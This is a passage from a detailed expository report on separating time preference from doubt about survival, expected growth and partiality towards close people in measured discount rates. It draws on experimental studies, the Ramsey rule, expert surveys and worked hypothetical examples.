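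To test the connection, Epper and colleagues measured how much 112 students in Zurich distorted probabilities by having them choose between lotteries and sure amounts. The students also chose between 60 francs the next day and a larger sum in two or four months. Students who distorted probabilities more had discount rates that fell more with delay. For each 0.1 decrease in α, the rate fell about two percentage points more between two and four months. Sex, age, income and scores on a short reasoning test did not explain the pattern. It is still a correlation, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between students.

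The researchers tried to make payment credible by sending official vouchers by registered mail, but they still could not separate doubt about payment from time preference. The average choices fit either a 99% yearly chance of payment with time preference of about 8.5%, or a yearly chance just under 97% with no time preference.

In the example, the person's belief justifies a discount of 1% in the first year, but their choices show 10%. A developer who wants to keep well-founded doubts also has to decide whether the other nine percentage points, which come from distortion, are an attitude to risk that deserves respect or an error.

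### Guaranteeing that people exist and that the benefit arrives

The most direct way to measure the effect of doubt is to remove it for some respondents. Consider a hypothetical survey about a benefit 50 years away. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read nothing about risk, and their answers give the benefit a weight of 0.37. The other half read that the beneficiaries will certainly exist and will certainly receive it, and their answers give a weight of 0.61. The yearly rates are

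risk left open: −ln(0.37)/50 = 2.0%

risk removed: −ln(0.61)/50 = 1.0%

About one point of the 2% rate is therefore risk. The other point still combines time preference, partiality and expected growth.

A third group could separate doubt about existence from doubt about delivery. Suppose its members are told only that the beneficiaries will exist, and their answers give a weight of 0.41. Doubt about existence then accounts for ln(0.41/0.37)/50, or 0.2 percentage points, and doubt about delivery accounts for the remaining 0.8. A developer could replace the 0.8 with a better estimate for each programme.

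All of this requires respondents to believe the guarantee, and many probably would not. In Law and colleagues' Study 3a, 960 people read that experts put the chance that present efforts can reduce future risks at 10%, 50% or 90%. The three groups' own estimates then averaged 38.9%, 54.9% and 71.5%, rising by only about 0.4 percentage points for each point increase in the experts' figure. If that trend continued to 100%, people given a guarantee would still put the chance at only about 76% on average.

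The next table shows what the hypothetical answers would mean, depending on how likely respondents in the guaranteed group really thought it was that the people would exist. It divides the weight of 0.61 by that probability.

| Believed chance despite the guarantee | Weight without any doubt | Rate not due to risk | Rate due to risk | Believed chance when risk is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.61 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 61% |
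| 76% | 0.80 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 61% | 1.00 | 0% | 2.0% | 37% |

The choices are identical in all three rows, so an analyst who assumes that respondents believe the guarantee always reports the top row. If the bottom row is true, respondents have no time preference, and the analyst has mistaken their disbelief for a 1% rate of time preference.

### Asking people what they believe

A belief question can distinguish these cases. After the choices, the survey should ask both groups, "How likely did you think it was, from 0 to 100%, that these people would exist and receive the benefit?" The analyst can then check the answers against the table, where dividing the weight by the believed chance gives the same result for both groups in each row. Answers of 76% and 46% would pass, since 0.61/0.76 and 0.37/0.46 are both about 0.80. Answers of 76% and 70% would fail, and the analyst would know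 that something other than the stated beliefs differed between the groups.

Takahashi and colleagues show why the check is needed. They gave 31 students in Tokyo hypothetical choices between money now and 1,000 yen after delays of up to 25 years, then asked how sure the students were that they would get the delayed money. Stated confidence fell with delay along a hyperbolic curve. Students whose confidence fell faster also discounted more (a rank correlation of 0.47), which suggests the confidence ratings contain real information.

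But the students' stated doubts were too large to match their choices. The typical student thought there was about a 60% chance of receiving money due in a year, while the study's median discounting parameter implies that the money kept about 85% of its value. An analyst who divided the 85% by the 60% would get a negative rate of time preference, meaning that students who fully accounted for the 60% chance when choosing must have preferred to wait. It is more likely that the question about their chance of being paid raised doubts that had not occurred to them while choosing.

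Answers about one's own survival are easier to check against events. Chao and colleagues cite a finding that Americans' answers predicted their actual mortality, and *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* cites evidence that Americans who expect to live longer claim their public pensions later. Nobody can check answers against events when the question is whether people will exist in 300 years, so the analyst has to rely on whether beliefs and choices vary together.

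Comparing people who happen to hold different beliefs would not be enough for this, since someone who cares little about the future may also be gloomy about it. A better design assigns several stated odds at random, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, and asks for beliefs under each. The analyst then uses only the differences in belief that the assigned odds produced, and estimates a in

ln D(50) = a · ln(believed chance) − 50 · (rate not due to risk)

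If a is close to 1, people act fully on their stated beliefs. If a is close to 0, their stated beliefs hardly affect their choices. If a changes along the scale, with a stronger reaction near certainty, people probably distort probabilities. Testing only a single guarantee would hide this distortion. For example, with h = 1% and α = 0.5, removing all doubt at 50 years changes the rate by 1.4 points, although the belief itself justifies a change of only 1 point.

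Changing the odds of success may also change how much people care about future generations. In Law and colleagues' Study 3b, 1,803 people read that experts put the chance of success at either 10% or 90%. Those who read 90% felt a slightly stronger moral obligation to future generations (a difference of 0.19 standard deviations). Study 4 tested the reverse effect by having some of its 1,098 participants reflect on the moral importance of future people. Their beliefs about success did not change, and Law and colleagues conclude that beliefs shape concern, not the reverse. But the exercise raised concern by only four points out of 100, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on beliefs.

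If guaranteeing that future people will exist makes respondents care more about them, some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 is a change in values, which the analyst would wrongly count as risk. The analyst can check for this by asking both groups how much they think they owe to people living in 50 years. If the group given the guarantee reports owing more, risk probably accounts for less than one percentage point of the 2% rate.

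## Separating expected growth from time preference

A guarantee that future people will exist and receive a benefit doesn't specify how well off they will be. If the benefit is money, respondents who expect the recipients to be richer have a reason other than the delay to give it less weight. To adjust for this, an analyst needs to know how much richer respondents expect people to become (g) and how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer (η).

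### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a person spends c₀ a year now and expects to spend c₀·exp(gt) a year in t years. They give up a small sum ε today and get back ε·exp(rt) then. An extra pound is worth c^(−η) to someone who spends c, so the transfer has

cost now: ε · c₀^(−η)

gain later: ε · exp(rt) · exp(−ρt) · c₀^(−η) · exp(−ηgt)

If the person is indifferent, the two are equal. Everything cancels except the exponents, which must add up to zero, so

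r = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, which the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. It leaves out partiality and doubt about survival.

Suppose the person's rate on money is 4% and they expect 2% growth. They may have ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, or ρ = 3% and η = 0.5. Both versions make the same small transfers, but they differ once a developer removes pure time preference. The first then discounts at 3% and the second at 1%, so £100 in 50 years is worth £22 today to the first and £61 to the second. Knowing η alone would not determine ρ either. With η = 1, ρ is 1% if the person expects 3% growth, and 3% if they expect 1% growth.

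### Two ways to measure curvature

Laboratory rates are often above 25% a year, so a growth term of two or three points can explain little of them. But curvature also affects them because the larger payment makes the person richer on the day it arrives, so each pound of it is worth less. The person who found £100 today as good as £125 in a year has a discount factor of 0.80 and a rate of 25% if value is proportional to money. With η = 0.5, value is proportional to the square root of the sum, so the discount factor is √0.80 = 0.89 and the rate is 12%.

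Joint elicitation measures η with gambles. In a standard task, people choose ten times between a safe lottery, whose two prizes are close together, and a risky one, whose prizes are far apart. The chance of the higher prize rises from one choice to the next. The longer someone keeps choosing the safe lottery, the higher the estimate of η. The analyst then applies that estimate to the same person's choices between sooner and later payments.

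*Recent Developments in the Experimental Elicitation of Time Preference* (Cheung, 2016) reviews the best-known application, a 2008 study by Steffen Andersen and colleagues. They gave 253 Danish adults a choice between 3,000 kroner in a month and a larger sum up to two years later. The estimated discount rate was 25.2% assuming no curvature in utility and 10.1% after correcting for curvature. In a similar study of 103 American students by Susan Laury and colleagues, the correction lowered the rate from 55.5% to 14.1%.

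Convex time budgets measure curvature without gambles. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, gave 97 students in California 45 budgets of 100 tokens each to divide between an earlier and a later date. In one budget, a token was worth 16 cents that day or 20 cents five weeks later. Someone with high curvature will spread the money over both dates, while someone with almost none will put nearly all of it wherever it is worth most. The best division satisfies

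ln(later payment / earlier payment) = (ln P − ρk)/η

where k is the delay and P is the return for waiting, here 20/16 = 1.25. The analyst can infer η from how strongly the division responds to P, and ρ from how it responds to k. For example, a student with no time preference would put 52 of these tokens on the later date if η = 0.74, the figure from the Danish gambles, but 93 if η = 0.08.

The students behaved more like the second case. About 70% of their choices put every token on one date, and the estimate of η was 0.08. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated discount rates of 25% to 35% a year.

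The equation also allows ρ to be estimated without knowing the curvature, η. When the two payments are equal, the left side is zero, so ρ = ln P / k for any η. An analyst can therefore look for the return at which a person divides the money evenly, or switches from taking everything early to taking everything late. Bommier and Lanz start from the same idea when they define the discount factor as the trade-off between two dates with consumption held constant.

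Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, used both methods on the same 58 students. Cheung measured curvature by offering 122 Australian students bundles that paid on both dates. The earlier bundle spread the money more evenly in some lists and the later one did in others, so a general preference for the more even bundle would indicate curvature.

| Participants | Source of η | Estimated η | Rate with no curvature | Corrected rate |
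|---|---|---|---|---|
| 253 Danish adults (Andersen and colleagues) | Gambles | 0.74 | 25% | 10% |
| 58 American students (Andreoni and colleagues) | Gambles | 0.45 | 102% | 47% |
| The same 58 students | Convex time budgets | 0.05–0.07 | 102% | 63–74% |
| 122 Australian students (Cheung) | Bundles paid on two dates | 0.02 | 64% | 63% |

The third row overstates the effect of curvature. With η between 0.05 and 0.07, the correction alone would lower 102% only to 92–95%. The rest of the fall must come from the change of task or from chance, since the standard errors are 15 to 39 percentage points.

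### Whether gambles reveal the right curvature

Standard theory uses one value function for both risk and time, and joint elicitation depends on this assumption. But a person could dislike gambles without disliking uneven income over time, or the reverse.

Studies that measure the curvature of people's utility in both gambles and choices over time mostly find that the two differ. The students in Cheung's study had an η of 0.55 in gambles and 0.02 over time. In a study of 52 French students by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, utility was clearly curved for gambles, but the choices over time were consistent with no curvature.

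*Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) provides weaker evidence, despite having the most direct title. Andreoni and Sprenger added risk to convex time budgets and concluded that people have a direct preference for certainty. When both payments were certain, 81% of choices put all the money on one date, compared with 26% when each payment had a 50% chance of arriving. However, a separate lottery decided each payment, so splitting the money lowered the chance of getting nothing from 50% to 25%. This gave people a reason to split the money even if their utility had the same curvature for risk and time. Cheung repeated the experiment in two versions that removed this advantage. The effect disappeared in one and shrank substantially in the other.

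Arthur Attema and colleagues estimated discount rates without measuring curvature. They asked 104 Dutch students to choose between receiving a fixed payment on every date in the first part of a year and receiving it on every date in the rest. Because every payment is the same size, its value cancels out of the comparison. Someone who finds payments in the first 24 weeks as good as payments in the last 28 has an annual discount rate of about 35%, which was the study's estimate. This did not differ significantly from the rate found by joint elicitation, which indirectly supports using curvature measured from gambles.

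Andreoni and colleagues compared the methods by how well they predicted choices. The average estimates from joint elicitation correctly predicted 3% of the convex-budget choices, while those from the convex budgets predicted 45%. This comparison favours the convex-budget estimates, which were fitted to those same choices. But they also predicted 81% of the ordinary choices between two payments, the same share as the joint-elicitation estimates, which were fitted to that data. The tie is unsurprising, because high curvature with a low discount rate can predict much the same choices between single payments as low curvature with a high rate.

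In 2024 Cheung still found no gold standard for measuring time preference. For small payments over a few weeks, the evidence favours measuring utility curvature from choices over time. This doesn't imply that η in the Ramsey rule is close to zero.

### What people would have spent anyway

Cheung points out that all these methods assume people spend each payment on the day they receive it. Suppose instead that the person choosing between £100 and £125 adds the money to a monthly budget of £1,000, and that η = 0.5 applies to their total spending. The £100 raises the square root of their spending by 1.54 and the £125 raises it by 1.92. The discount factor is 1.54/1.92 = 0.80 and the rate is about 24%, almost the same as with no curvature. A person whose utility from total spending is substantially curved can therefore appear to have almost linear utility in an experiment with small payments.

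Expected growth also affects the rate through this background consumption. If the person expects a monthly budget of £1,050 next year, the £125 adds only 1.87 units of utility, and the rate falls to about 21.5%. This drop of nearly three percentage points is close to the ηg of 2.5% that the Ramsey rule would subtract.

The same reasoning counts against using gambles to measure the curvature of utility. Someone who adds a £20 prize to a monthly budget should hardly mind the risk of losing it, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. People's caution in small gambles therefore probably doesn't reflect the curvature of utility over total spending, which the Ramsey rule uses.

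If people can save and borrow, their choices could also reflect interest rates instead of ρ. Someone who can borrow at 8% should take any later payment that returns more than 8%, however impatient they are. But Andreoni and Sprenger note that explaining this argument to participants made them only slightly more patient.

### Asking people what growth they expect

Economists usually estimate the curvature of total spending by comparing how fast spending grew with the interest rate at the time. To do this they must assume what people expected, and their estimates vary widely. *Subjective Intertemporal Substitution* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2015) uses stated expectations instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 American household heads each month, asking how much they expect overall prices and their own spending to rise.

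The method rearranges the Ramsey rule as

g = (r − ρ)/η

where r is now the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth in spending that the household plans. Two households may both see a 5% interest rate, but one expects 2% inflation and the other 4%, so they face real rates of 3% and 1%. If η = 2, the first should plan spending growth one percentage point higher. Crump and colleagues estimated a response of 0.5 to 0.8 points for each point of interest, which implies an η between about 1.25 and 2. Marencak and Nghiem (2024) apply the approach to consumers in the euro area.

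These values are many times those from convex time budgets. For a 4% rate on money and 2% growth, η = 1.5 gives ρ = 1%, while η = 0.08 gives ρ = 3.8%. The survey values are the better choice for long-run growth because they concern total spending. However, planned spending also rose with expected income, even in households with no obvious difficulty borrowing, which the basic theory does not predict. The method also does not isolate ρ, because the constant in the equation includes people's caution about an uncertain future.

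Researchers can tell survey respondents how well off distant generations will be. In the earlier hypothetical survey, respondents with a guarantee gave a benefit in 50 years a weight of 0.61, or a discount rate of 1% a year. Suppose the benefit is £100 per recipient, and another group is also told that the recipients will be exactly as well off as people today. Their answers give a weight of 0.78, or 0.5% a year. Expected growth then accounts for the other half a percentage point. If the first group had expected recipients to be twice as rich as people today, η is ln(0.78/0.61)/ln 2, or about 0.35. As with survival, the analyst has to ask whether respondents believed what they were told.

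Researchers should ask respondents for a range of expected growth as well as an average. With η = 1, an extra pound is worth two-thirds as much to people who are certain to be 1.5 times as rich. If they are equally likely to be twice as rich or no richer, it is worth three-quarters as much on average (the mean of 1/2 and 1). Over 50 years, the growth term is 0.8% a year in the first case and under 0.6% in the second, so an analyst who knew only the average would subtract too much from the discount rate in the second case.

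### A consistency test from experts

If an analyst calculates ρ by subtracting ηg from the overall rate, the Ramsey rule always fits, because ρ absorbs the remainder. Testing the rule requires measuring every part separately. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Discounting disentangled* by surveying economists who had published on discounting. They asked what values of ρ, η and g an international organisation should use over more than 100 years, and separately what overall rate it should use for public projects. They specified that the projects' costs and benefits already accounted for risk. Of the 197 experts who responded, 185 gave numbers.

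| Quantity | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0 to 8% |
| Curvature, η | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth, g | 1.7% | 1.6% | −2 to 5% |
| Overall rate recommended | 2.3% | 2% | 0 to 10% |
| Overall rate implied by ρ + ηg | 3.5% | 3% | – |

Only 36 experts recommended the rate that their own components implied, and some of those may have reached it without using the rule. If the experts had followed the rule exactly, a one-point increase in either ρ or ηg would have gone with a one-point increase in the overall rate. The actual increases were 0.32 points for ρ and 0.11 points for ηg. An analyst who subtracted the mean growth term from the mean overall rate would conclude that the experts' ρ was about −0.1%, although they had stated 1.1%.

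Uncertainty about growth explains part of the gap. If σ is the amount by which growth typically varies from year to year, the extended Ramsey rule is

r = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

With η = 1.35 and a conventional σ of 3.6%, the last term lowers the rate by only 0.2 points, but the mean gap is 1.2 points. For that term to explain the gap, the 97 experts who recommended less than the simple rule implied would have needed an average σ of 11%. Some may have had rare disasters in mind. Others wrote that the rate should decline over time, or that environmental goods will become scarcer and so more valuable relative to money. Those who recommended more than the rule implied often argued that a project should earn at least what the government's money could earn elsewhere.

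The experts agreed much more about the overall rate than about its components. Seventy-seven percent found a rate of 2% acceptable, but the experts' values for ρ alone ranged from 0 to 8%. Agreement on an overall rate is therefore poor evidence that experts agree on the reasons for it.

The same test works for any decomposition. An analyst can ask people for the overall trade-off and for each component separately, then report the part of the overall trade-off that the components don't explain as a remainder. If the remainder is as large as ρ, the analyst cannot yet say how much of the rate to remove.

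These expert answers cannot replace measurements of lay choices. Drupp and colleagues asked what a government should do, and on average the experts gave 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38% to forecast returns on financial assets. An economist may recommend ρ = 0 for public projects and still be impatient with their own money. Members of the public also may not share the experts' forecast of 1.7% growth, and a person who expects decline has a negative growth term.

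However, the survey weakens the case for assuming the Ramsey rule when interpreting lay choices. Most people who knew the formula and had just stated its components gave an overall rate that did not match, so an analyst has little reason to expect people who have never seen the formula to follow it. Lay respondents may also depart from the rule for different reasons. Many experts explained their departures, whereas a lay respondent might never have thought about growth.

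### When the outcome is a life or wellbeing

The term ηg doesn't apply to lives, so expected growth matters only if it changes what the respondent thinks the programme will achieve. Suppose a respondent finds saving 200 people in 25 years as good as saving 100 now, which implies a discount rate of 2.8% a year. If they also think that better medicine or a richer government would save 30% of the 200 anyway, the programme adds only 140 lives. Each future life then has a weight of 100/140 = 0.71 relative to a present one, and the implied rate falls to about 1.35%. The belief about rescue therefore accounts for 1.4 points of the original 2.8%. An analyst who instead subtracted the Green Book's 2% growth term would leave only 0.8% for everything else.

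Progress can also make a later rescue more valuable. If the respondent expects people saved today to live another 40 years and people saved in 25 years to live another 50, the 140 later lives amount to 7,000 years of life, compared with 4,000 for the 100 present ones. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the rate not due to growth from 1.35% to 2.2%. An analyst therefore needs to ask respondents how many people they expect would survive without the programme and how long those it saves would live, because a general question about economic growth would not reveal either.

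Whether ηg applies to wellbeing depends on the unit used for the benefit in a survey. If the benefit is a year without severe pain, the amount of good is already fixed, so curvature does not reduce it. If the benefit is a cash payment intended to improve wellbeing, richer recipients will gain less from it, so ηg applies.

The difference between people's discount rates for money and for health is probably not a good measure of the growth term. Only the rate for money should include ηg, so the rate for health should be lower. But *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. Subtracting the health rate from the money rate would therefore suggest that people expect to become poorer. More likely, they treat money and health differently for reasons unrelated to growth.

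## Separating partiality towards close people from time preference

Suppose neither doubt about survival nor expected progress explains why a respondent gives lives in 25 years half the weight of lives today. The respondent may care less about what happens later, or care less about the people it happens to. Frederick distinguishes discounting one's own future utility from discounting other people's. Putting off a dentist's appointment moves a cost between two dates in one life, whereas turning down a programme for people in 2050 is a choice between different people as well as different dates. Discount rates from choices within one life, which include most laboratory rates, are therefore a poor guide to how much people discount the wellbeing of later generations.

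Even choices about oneself can involve something like partiality. Frederick's doctoral dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), discusses philosophers who argue that the complexity of personal identity justifies discounting one's own future. A person who feels only loosely connected to their 70-year-old self may treat that self partly as someone else.

### Four weights instead of one

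Suppose a respondent gives these weights to the same benefit, depending on who receives it and when:

| Beneficiary | Now | In 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stranger | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The delay halves the weight in both rows, so the time factor is 0.5 and ρ is 2.8% a year. Being a stranger halves the weight in both columns, so the closeness factor is also 0.5.

If we know only that a respondent gives a stranger in 25 years a quarter of the weight of a relative today, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from partiality and how much from time preference. The pollution survey has this problem, because the people saved this year might include the respondent's family, while those saved in 25 years are more likely to be strangers.

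If the two factors multiply, three of the weights are enough to calculate both, and the fourth can be used to check that they multiply. If the stranger in 25 years had a weight of 0.35, the time factor would be 0.5 for relatives and 0.7 for strangers. The yearly rates would then be 2.8% and 1.4%, so no single ρ would describe the respondent.

The relative must also be equally close to the respondent at both dates, which rules out comparing a niece today with a great-niece in 25 years. Asking about the same niece at both dates solves this, but only for delays within her lifetime.

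### Measuring social distance

Psychologists call the fall in weight with social distance social discounting. In the usual method, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their dearest friend or relative at 1 and a mere acquaintance at 100. They then choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given rank, N. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount people would give up so that someone else received $75 fell hyperbolically with distance:

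w(N) = 1/(1 + sN)

Here s measures how steeply the weight falls. With s = 0.05, a participant would give up $50 for person 10 to receive $75, but only $12.50 for person 100.

Delay discounting and social discounting often have the same hyperbolic shape, but they respond differently to the size of the reward. Rachlin and Jones (2008) reported in *Social discounting and delay discounting* that people discount larger sums less steeply for delay and more steeply for social distance. This is evidence that the two are not a single tendency. However, Story, Kurth‐Nelson and colleagues (2020) note in *Social discounting of pain* that people who discount more steeply for delay also tend to discount more steeply for social distance. An analyst who compares people but measures only their impatience may therefore attribute some of the effects of selfishness to impatience.

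The method's main weakness when applied to distant generations is that its list stops at acquaintances, so it includes no complete strangers or people not yet born.

Some experiments ask people to trade closeness directly against delay. In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, 92 Japanese students chose between 7,500 yen for themselves after a delay and 7,500 yen for someone else immediately. A student who is indifferent gives their own delayed money the same weight as the other person's immediate money. This gives one equation with two unknowns, so the analyst still needs to measure one of the weights separately.

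### Studies that cross closeness with delay

If the effects of closeness and time on a reward's value multiply, delaying both rewards equally should not affect a choice between money for oneself and money for someone else, because the time factor cancels. *Future altruism* (Yi, Charlton and colleagues, 2011) tested this in two experiments with hypothetical money. Adding a delay to both rewards made people more generous, though long delays did not have a clearly greater effect than short ones. One possible reason is that immediate money is extra attractive only when it is one's own.

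*Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism when the beneficiary is socially distant* (Osiński and Karbowski, 2017) used delays that were further apart, at zero, one day, one month and five years. Its 161 Polish students chose between a fixed hypothetical sum for another person and a smaller one for themselves, both due on the same date. The table shows the average sum for themselves that the students valued as much as the other person's reward, as a share of that reward.

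| Rank of the other person | Both now | Both in a month | Both in five years | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | +6% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | +26% |
| 60 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 | +45% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | +62% |

If the students applied one time factor to everybody, every row would be flat. If they discounted all other people's money at one common rate, lower than the rate for their own, every row would rise by the same percentage. Neither pattern appeared, and Osiński and Karbowski confirmed the interaction on the logarithms of the answers, which is the right test because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

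Suppose a student halves the weight on their own money over five years, a rate of about 14% a year. The last row then implies that money for person 100 keeps 81% of its weight, a rate of about 4% a year. An analyst who applied the student's own rate to money for an acquaintance would greatly overstate how much the student discounts it.

Charlton, Yi and colleagues (2013), in *Now for Me, Later for Us?*, combined delay and social distance in one discount function. In the additive version, the weight is

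1/(1 + kt + sN)

so an extra delay matters less when the other person is already distant. Osiński and Karbowski think this version predicts their results. It gets the direction right but not the size. If k is set to reproduce the rise for person 100, and the distance terms to match the immediate answers, the share for person 1 should go from 0.74 to 0.83 and the share for person 5 from 0.50 to 0.63. Neither share moved nearly that much. The data also have a flaw, because every student answered the questions in order of increasing delay. Some of the growing generosity may come from having spent longer on the task.

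Choices over real money give a similar result. In *Intertemporal Altruism* (Chopra, Eisenhauer and colleagues, 2021), 244 people in Bonn made choices that could earn them up to €200 and send up to €800 to a charity treating tuberculosis in India. Participants discounted delay at the same rate whether they were choosing between two payments to themselves or between two donations. But when they chose between money for themselves and a donation on the same date, they became more generous as that date moved further away. At the earliest date, three days later, they required about €2.07 for the charity to give up €1 for themselves. With a delay of a year, they required significantly less.

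No fixed set of four weights can produce both results. If a year's delay reduces the value of one's own money and of donations by the same factor, the delay cannot change the ratio between them. Chopra and colleagues suggest that part of the satisfaction of giving comes when people make the choice, regardless of when the money arrives.

Suppose, for example, that choosing to donate any amount brings immediate satisfaction worth €10, and each euro donated is worth another 40 cents to the donor when it arrives. Donating €100 is then as good as receiving €50. If both payments are delayed by a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the €50 is worth €45 today, but the satisfaction is still worth €10 because it comes at the time of the choice. A donation of about €97 is now enough to match the €50, so the ratio of the donation to the donor's own payment falls from 2 to 1.94. In a choice between two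 donations, both bring the same €10 of satisfaction, so it cancels and the analyst sees ordinary discounting.

Chopra and colleagues' fitted model implies that people would rather donate €50 than receive it once the delay exceeds 8.5 years. They observed no delays longer than a year, so this prediction is a reason to distrust the model over long periods.

These studies mostly ask people to choose between themselves and others, so the choices are also affected by the chooser's own impatience and the pleasure of giving. A survey about future generations can largely avoid both by asking respondents to choose only between other people, as in the table of relatives and strangers.

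People seem more patient when choosing for others. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are on the Family Tree* (Ziegler and Tunney, 2012), participants chose between sooner and later rewards for relatives, and discounted less for more distant ones. In *The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective*, 63 participants discounted about a quarter less for a distant person than for themselves, but the difference between a close and a distant person was too small to be reliable. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) reviews an experiment in which people allocated paid work over three weeks. They gave disproportionate weight to immediate rewards when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for others.

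### Do people discount future generations for time at all?

Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that choices about later generations most plausibly show that people care less about those who are socially distant. On this reading, the date matters only because later people tend to be more distant.

He argues, in part, that impatience requires experiencing the wait. Someone may prefer one cookie now to two in ten hours, but the preference should weaken if they will spend those hours unconscious and feel that only seconds have passed. Nobody experiences the centuries after their death, so impatience is an odd explanation for discounting benefits that arrive then.

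Greene also cites experiments suggesting that time bias mainly concerns one's own experiences. In one, by Eugene Caruso and colleagues, people awarded more compensation for future work than for past work only when the work was their own. But this experiment compares the past with the future, and someone could care about that difference without caring whether a benefit comes in 10 years or 50. Greene and colleagues (2021) looked for the same contrast between preferences for oneself and for others, but did not find it.

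Greene also argues that a model based on social distance is a more charitable interpretation of people's choices, because it gives them an intelligible reason, while a model based on time makes their choices seem arbitrary. His example is Cleopatra deciding whether to give up a dessert to save a stranger far in the future. Greene finds it implausible that she would care whether the stranger lived in 1522 or 2022, though she might care whether the stranger was a queen.

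For someone inferring values from choices, charity is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It may be a good assumption, but people sometimes have arbitrary preferences, and choices alone cannot show that these people don't.

Social distance should rise quickly over the first few generations and then level off, which fits the flattening weights that Law and colleagues found between 1,000 and 100,000 years. But it doesn't easily explain discounting over the first few years. In the pollution survey, the median respondent wanted 2.3 lives saved in five years for each life saved today. Nearly everyone who will be alive in five years is alive already, and today's strangers will be no more distant then. Pure time preference or doubt about the programme seems a likelier cause.

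Greene could reply that delay makes people feel more distant, and he cites research suggesting that delay affects such choices only through perceived closeness. That reply would make the thesis harder to test, because delay would then be one of the causes of social distance.

### Can partiality justify a positive rate?

Mogensen asks whether people could be justified in discounting this way. The usual objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth doesn't affect their moral status. Mogensen answers that caring more about someone doesn't require thinking that others have a lower status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think everyone should care most about her. In the same way, the present generation may have special reason to care about its children, less reason to care about its grandchildren, and so on. He calls this discounting for kinship.

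The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would say that someone may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would judge the case differently if the one were the child of the person diverting it.

Parfit also argued that a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. Mogensen accepts this, which strongly limits the discount rate. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person today would be worth 1,710 people in 500 years, which is acceptable only to someone who also values one of their own above 1,710 present strangers. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, he thinks it plausible that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500. At the 2.8% rate in the pollution example, it would fall below that level after about 224 years.

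Kinship therefore implies a falling discount rate. Suppose a parent gives their child a weight of 1 and any stranger 0.1, and the extra 0.9 for family halves with each 25-year generation. The weight on descendants falls from 1 to 0.55 over the first 25 years, a rate of 2.4% a year. The rate is 0.8% between years 100 and 125, and about 0.03% between years 225 and 250.

Comparing strangers can test whether kinship alone explains a respondent's discounting, because kinship gives no reason to prefer a stranger today to a stranger in 25 years. A respondent moved only by kinship would give both strangers in the earlier table a weight of 0.5, while the weight on relatives fell. Any fall in the weight on strangers would suggest another cause, such as pure time preference.

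The test can fail if respondents answer on behalf of a group. Mogensen imagines two parents who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. The three are a child of each parent and a stranger. Neither parent has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save both children. He argues that humanity may likewise have reason to favour the next generation as a whole, since all its members are somebody's children. Someone who thinks this way about climate policy would give less weight to strangers in later generations, even without any pure time preference.

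Survey questions should therefore make clear whose decision it is. Respondents are prompted to think as members of a group when asked "Which programme should your government fund?", while their answers to "Which would you pay for?" are more likely to reflect their ties to people close to them.

### When lateness and distance move together

Over 25 years, a researcher can find relatives and strangers at both dates. Over 300 years, or about 12 generations, the distinction nearly disappears. Someone born then could have up to 4,096 ancestors in today's generation, so being one of them is hardly a close tie. The table loses its future relative, and the analyst has only three weights:

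present relative 1, present stranger 0.5, future stranger 0.25

Dividing the last weight by the one before still gives 0.5, but this ratio is the time factor only if a stranger in 300 years feels no more distant to the respondent than a stranger today. The future stranger may speak a different language and share none of the respondent's customs. If that added distance alone halves the weight, the respondent has no pure time preference.

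Researchers can try to vary the respondent's tie to future people while holding the date fixed, for example by asking about people in 300 years who live in the respondent's home town and keep up its traditions, and about people at that date with no such link. They could also hold the tie fixed and vary the date. Greene imagines learning that philosophy will stop soon after one's death and resume many years later, when people will begin by reading the work from before the break. A survey could vary the length of this break. If respondents give the later readers a weight of 0.6 after a 100-year break and 0.4 after a 300-year break, with the same connection in both cases, the remaining discount rate is 0.2% a year.

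Another approach is to ask respondents how close they feel to the beneficiaries, then compare the weight they give future people with the weight they give present strangers who feel equally distant. If future people get a weight of 0.25 and the matched strangers 0.3, the time factor is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. But if future people feel distant partly because they live later, matching on closeness also removes some of the effect of time.

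In the limiting case, the only tie between people is that they live at the same time. Soldiers who fought in the same war often feel solidarity without having met, and Mogensen considers whether living through the same historical moment could create a similar bond. He thinks any such bond would be very weak. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference for Wellbeing*, are more sympathetic to discounting. They argue that concern should fall over time for several practical reasons, including special duties, and that these reasons are closely connected to our place in space and time.

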